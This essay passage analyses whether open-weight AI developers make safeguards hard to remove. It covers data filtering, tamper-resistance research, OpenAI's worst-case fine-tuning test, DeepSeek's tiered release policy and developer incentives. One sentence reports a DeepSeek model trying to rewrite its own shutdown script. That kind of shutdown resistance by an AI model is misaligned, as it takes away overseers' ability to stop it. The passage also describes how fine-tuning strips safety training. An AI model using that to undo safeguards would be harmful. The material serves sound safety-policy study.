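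There is much less evidence that uncensored versions pushed Meta into answering harmful requests. Al Hasan and Biswas found that unsafe responses to harmful prompts stayed below 0.12% from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 in their test on social groups. People who wanted harmful answers could get them from a modified version, so Meta didn't have to choose between those people and its business users.

Stability AI had a harder choice, because its filter removed capabilities that fine-tuners couldn't easily restore, so they stayed with the older version. The company then loosened the filter. Ordinary safety training may survive commercially because it is so easy to remove. Northlake loses almost no adoption over a refusal that Mara can train away in an afternoon, but she might choose another model if she couldn't remove it.

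This lost adoption is d in the earlier calculation. Suppose that all the models built on Heron are worth $20 million a year to Northlake, and that everyone who would have made an uncensored version of Heron leaves for a rival. If they make up 2.5% of fine-tuners, as the Qwen figures would suggest, Northlake loses $500,000 a year. If they make up 11%, as with Llama, it loses $2.2 million, more than the $2 million that the calculation allowed for the safeguard's entire cost.

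But most of them wouldn't leave over a narrow safeguard. Mara wants a model that writes love scenes, and she would probably never notice if Heron-Velvet still refused to help with nerve agents.

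## Would developers make safeguards harder to remove if blame reached them?

Northlake might lose very few fine-tuners by adding a safeguard that covered only nerve agents. But the safeguard would have to last, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo ordinary safety training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) go further in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, saying that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. At best, a developer can make removal so tedious and expensive that most people give up.

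### Filtering the training data

Safety training teaches a model to withhold dangerous material it has learned. If the developer instead removes that material from the training data, the model never learns it, and a fine-tuner who wants it has to add it to the model.

The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They filtered out text related to biological threats, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data, then tried to teach them the missing knowledge. The models still substantially resisted learning it after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (a step is one adjustment of the weights) on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the earlier defences in the comparison could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

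Mara needed only 30 million tokens to make Heron-Velvet, and romantic stories are much easier to find than text about dangerous biology.

The filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. If training Heron cost $50 million, Northlake would make a one-time payment of under $500,000. Other losses are harder to predict. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the experiment, note that the filter threw away many harmless documents. A developer also may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and would then have to start again.

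Filtering has other limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. They were also tiny by current standards, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each document, need more extensive filtering. OpenAI filtered the training data of its open-weight model gpt-oss, but its researchers found that this had little effect.

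Filtering also works much better against some dangers than others. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can produce a durable safeguard, but filtering to make a model less toxic or less willing to answer harmful requests does not. Hacking is a difficult case because the same knowledge helps people defend computers.

Filtering training data would therefore not have prevented most of the incidents that have caused embarrassment so far. Chai's chatbot, for example, told a man that his family was dead, which required no specialist knowledge that a filter could have removed. Sexual images are an exception, since the filter on Stable Diffusion 2 reduced the share of derivatives that were explicit.

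### Training for tamper resistance

A developer can also try to protect a safeguard after the model has learned the dangerous material. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attempt to remove the safeguard, then adjusts the weights to make the attempt less effective. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that safeguards trained this way survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, although the protected model did worse on tests of ordinary knowledge.

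In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi and colleagues retested the method and a similar one, and found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning could defeat both. Che and colleagues (2025) needed no more than 16 steps of fine-tuning to undo even the leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

These experiments used different models and different fine-tuning from *Deep Ignorance*, so the 16 steps and the 10,000 aren't directly comparable. But the gap is large enough to suggest that keeping knowledge out of a model is much easier than suppressing it afterwards.

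A less ambitious kind of tamper resistance, which protects safeguards only from accidental damage, might be more practical. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, repeat the warning that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. A bank that fine-tuned Heron on its own customer service records would benefit from refusals that survived this. Northlake could build them without having to defeat anyone who was trying to remove them, but they would not stop Mara.

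### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer that can't make its safeguards last can at least test what its model could do without them. OpenAI did this before August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The month before, it had postponed the release to run more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that nobody can take weights back once they are out.

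Wallace and colleagues describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the modified versions with other models. The modified versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold in both areas. Compared with open-weight models already available, gpt-oss added at most slightly to what was possible in biology. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

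The test is more realistic than the usual safety score because it assumes that the safeguards will fail. A developer could also use it to answer the question that the two senators asked Meta in 2023, about what the company had done to prevent abuse after release, although a good result would show only that the abuse wouldn't be very serious.

The test has two weaknesses. OpenAI tested its own model, though it asked outside experts to review the method, and it could only use the fine-tuning techniques and data available in 2025. Someone can fine-tune the same weights years later with better techniques and data. Casper and colleagues contrast this with GPT-4o, a closed model. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two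 open models, which had more than 3 million downloads a month.

### DeepSeek's new policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers to society. The summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek will now decide separately whether to approve each model for its own hosted service and for publication as open weights, so a model can be approved for one but not the other.

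For each of the four risks, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest existing open-weight model and with the leading models available only through a company's service. The table follows 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

| Tier | Where the model stands on a given risk | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
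| L2 | Level with that model or above it, but below the leading models | Analysis against DeepSeek's "red lines", safeguards, a test without filters, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with the leading models or above them | Analysis showing a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams including safety, legal, policy and product. DeepSeek also promises to keep the people who evaluate a model separate from those who manage its release.

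At the second tier, DeepSeek says it will prioritize safeguards that still work after release. This is the closest the policy comes to committing to tamper resistance, but it sets no standard that a safeguard has to meet.

DeepSeek's test without filters is also milder than OpenAI's. The filters around DeepSeek's hosted model don't come with the weights, so DeepSeek switches them off and tests the model without them. This is worth measuring, because in an assessment by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them. But the model still has its safety training in this test, which Mara's version would not. A developer that wanted to know what fine-tuners could do with its model would have to test a version like hers.

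The comparison with other open models creates another problem. Suppose Zhipu, whose latest model is already the strongest open one for cyberattacks, publishes an even more capable one. DeepSeek could then publish a more dangerous model than before under the ordinary procedure, because its model would be compared with a stronger one. This makes some sense, since a criminal who can already download Zhipu's model gains little from a weaker one. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful developer would set the standard for all. DeepSeek partly allows for this by recording a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as what it adds to existing models.

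Outsiders will find it hard to check how strictly DeepSeek applies the policy. According to ChinaTechNews, the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins. It does promise a model card with every release, giving the risks it assessed, a summary of the results and its reasons for publishing the model.

### Other developers

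Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without publishing the weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). It announced safeguards against dangerous uses at the same time (Radar Digital, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters*). By early December it had published the weights of a much smaller relative, Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, about a seventieth as many as the flagship. Alibaba had published the weights of its previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, but not those of Qwen3-Max in 2025.

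Google has long had a similar arrangement, keeping its Gemini models closed and publishing a family of smaller models called Gemma. It filters Gemma's training data for abuse material and personal information. In March 2025 it said it had specifically tested whether Gemma 3 could help people make harmful substances, because the model was better at science than earlier ones. It reported a low level of risk.

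Meta said in February 2025 that if a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, it would withhold the model until it had reduced the risk. Meta also filters its training data and publishes the Llama Guard filter.

Mistral has been more relaxed. In 2023, it wrote in the model card for its first instruction-following model that the model had no moderation mechanisms. In December 2025 it published a much larger model, Mistral Large 3, under the Apache licence. However, Mistral, Google and OpenAI have all signed the EU's code of practice, in which signatories promise lasting safeguards for models with systemic risk. No Chinese company was among the first signatories.

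None of these four companies seems to have published a test as thorough as OpenAI's, though they may have done more than they published. But Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often don't even state how much data the developer filtered out, so a customer who wanted to reward the more careful company would have little information to judge by.

### What made them act?

OpenAI's stated reason was that it couldn't recall the weights. Regulation probably wasn't decisive, because gpt-oss seems to have been trained with too little computing power for the EU to presume systemic risk. OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to worry about blame. People had brought up its name even over Chai and GPT-4chan, so it could expect plenty of attention if someone did harm with a model it had actually made. Concern for its reputation could therefore explain the decision, but there is a simpler explanation.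 OpenAI already had a procedure for testing its closed models for catastrophic risks, and its staff would have had to explain why they weren't applying it to a model they could never withdraw.

DeepSeek says it wants to manage the risks of open weights while keeping the benefits. It had known about the risks since at least September 2025, when it published research in *Nature* which found that open models were particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025). The policy came more than fourteen months later.

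Several other events could explain the timing. The South Korean bank breaches and the congressional report on Chinese models both came in the autumn of 2026. In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI, and The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes fears that the government might cut off foreign access to open models. 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI said it had paused training on internal models to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed training its next model.

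Most of these probably came too late to have prompted DeepSeek to start work on its policy. DeepSeek had itself commissioned Concordia AI's assessment, which examined a version of its V4-Pro model dated 13 August and came out on 25 November. Setting up a committee, commissioning an outside evaluation and agreeing on a policy must have taken months. The events of the autumn may still have affected when DeepSeek published the policy, or how strict it made the top tier.

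Official pressure began earlier. In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, encouraged open-source AI but also called for security and controllability. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them. In Washington, the June report *Red Lines* (2026) called advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to US national security and noted that Chinese developers were releasing it with open weights. DeepSeek can show both governments a published policy.

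DeepSeek may also have taken advice from other specialists. Its list of the benefits of open weights is almost word for word the same as one in the framework by Tse and colleagues, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, the international name for Zhipu. In both, the benefits are faster research, more innovation, greater transparency, local control of data and a society less dependent on any single point of failure, in that order. One list was probably adapted from the other, or both from a common draft. Concordia AI therefore seems to have had some influence on the policy. That would be consistent with real concern at DeepSeek, but a company that only wanted to look responsible might have hired the same advisers.

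DeepSeek's choice of risks is more revealing, because it suggests that public blame for something like Lull wasn't the company's main worry. The four areas are the ones that governments and safety researchers worry about most. They don't include fraud, fake nudes or bad medical advice, which are much more likely to put a derivative in the news.

Stan's report appeared three weeks after Cohere's accusation against Qwen, but there is no evidence that the accusation influenced Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed. Alibaba was losing billions of yuan a quarter on its models and apps, and it charges customers $1.50 per million input tokens for its best model, so it has an obvious reason not to give that model away.

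### Two explanations for weak protection

Few open-weight developers have made their safeguards hard to remove. This may be because they lose too little when a derivative does harm, or because no affordable method works well enough. More blame would help in the first case, but in the second it would punish Northlake for lacking a method that no developer has.

Tests of modified versions can help show whether developers lack the ability or the incentive to make safeguards harder to remove, because a developer doesn't need a working safeguard to run one. A basic test is also cheap, so cost wouldn't explain skipping it. A company that expected to be blamed would want to know the result before its critics did. If companies ran these tests and kept getting bad results, that would suggest the obstacle was technical, while not running them would suggest that the companies didn't expect to be blamed.

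None of the video model developers in Kamachee and colleagues' study reported running such a test, which suggests that their incentives are weak. However, a company's lawyers may prefer it not to know the result, because the result could become evidence in court. A missing test might then mean that the company feared blame too much, although that fear would not make the model safer.

Comparing developers with similar skills would also help show whether the obstacle is technical. Suppose an independent laboratory fine-tuned every major open model in the same way and published what share of dangerous requests each then answered. If Google's model answered 30% and Alibaba's 95%, Alibaba could hardly claim that nothing could be done. If they all answered about 95%, including models from companies that had spent heavily on making safeguards harder to remove, the technical explanation would look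 much stronger.

Changes over time could help distinguish between the two explanations if only one thing changed at a time. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, and no major improvement in tamper resistance appeared that month. If companies that sell in Europe started filtering more carefully while others didn't, the most likely reason would be their legal risk. If many developers adopted a cheap new method within months of its publication, with no change in the law or public opinion, they had probably been waiting for something that worked. Comparing companies that signed the EU's code with those that didn't is less informative, because the ones that signed may have been more careful to begin with.

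The evidence so far suggests that the answer depends on the kind of harm.

| Harm | Is there a safeguard that lasts? | Likelier obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Fairly good in small models, unproven in the largest | Some of each |
| Sexual images | Yes, filtering, but it cost Stability AI users | Incentives |
| Dangerous advice from a companion app | None that withstands deliberate fine-tuning | Technology |
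| Help with hacking | Unclear, since defenders need the same knowledge | Mostly technology |

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is the strongest evidence that the obstacle is technical. The company had plenty of money, skilled researchers and a high enough profile to attract blame, yet its filter did little. Stability AI, by contrast, had a working filter for sexual images and chose to loosen it.

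The two explanations also affect each other. Companies won't pay for research into lasting safeguards if they don't expect to be blamed when their models lack them, so the methods may be poor partly because the incentive has been weak. University researchers and small non-profits have done much of the work on tamper resistance, and they can't easily afford to test their methods on a model with a trillion parameters.

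### Other ways to respond to blame

Even if it were blamed, Northlake could stop publishing the weights, publish only smaller models, or say more firmly that derivatives are somebody else's responsibility, instead of making Heron's safeguards harder to remove.

The invented figures from earlier show how much this depends on the quality of the safeguard. Suppose Northlake takes all the blame for Heron's derivatives and expects this to cost it $30 million a year. The derivatives are worth $20 million a year to the company, and any safeguard would cost $2 million a year.

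If the only safeguard available cuts incidents by a twentieth, it saves Northlake $1.5 million, which is less than it costs. Northlake does best by closing the weights, giving up $20 million to avoid losing $30 million. If a better safeguard cuts incidents in half, it saves $15 million. Northlake would still expect to lose $15 million a year to blame, but adding the safeguard's $2 million cost brings the total to $17 million, less than the $20 million it would lose by closing. So it builds the safeguard and keeps publishing the weights.

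The same amount of blame can therefore lead to a safer open model or to no open model. While methods for making safeguards hard to remove remain poor, heavy blame is more likely to make the developer stop releasing its models openly. This would protect people from future versions of Heron, though copies of the old one would still circulate. It would also keep those future versions from the researchers, hospitals and small companies that had used Heron responsibly.

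At the second tier of its policy, DeepSeek will consider releasing a model in stages, an approach that Casper and colleagues recommend researching. Northlake could offer Heron only through its own service for six months, watch how people misused it, and fix what it could before publishing the weights. Unless it also let customers fine-tune Heron on its servers, it would learn less about fine-tuners, who mostly start work once they have the weights.

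Publishing smaller models, as Alibaba and Google do, limits the worst that a derivative can do. This is a reasonable precaution against biological weapons or sophisticated hacking, where ability matters most. But smaller models also take less computing power to modify and run. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning the largest models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups, though one such group can share its modified version with everyone else. Small models are also capable of the harms that have already happened, since GPT-J had only 6 billion parameters.

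Disclaiming responsibility takes almost no effort. According to 程, DeepSeek says its licence and acceptable use terms cover each of the harms it has identified. But DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which doesn't forbid any use. Unless DeepSeek changes the licence, the terms may help it explain itself to reporters but give it little power over anyone who breaks them.

DeepSeek's promise to publish its reasons for each release is riskier for the company. If a derivative of a future DeepSeek model helps someone carry out a serious cyberattack, investigators will be able to read which risks DeepSeek assessed and why it accepted them. DeepSeek would then find it much harder to blame only the fine-tuner.
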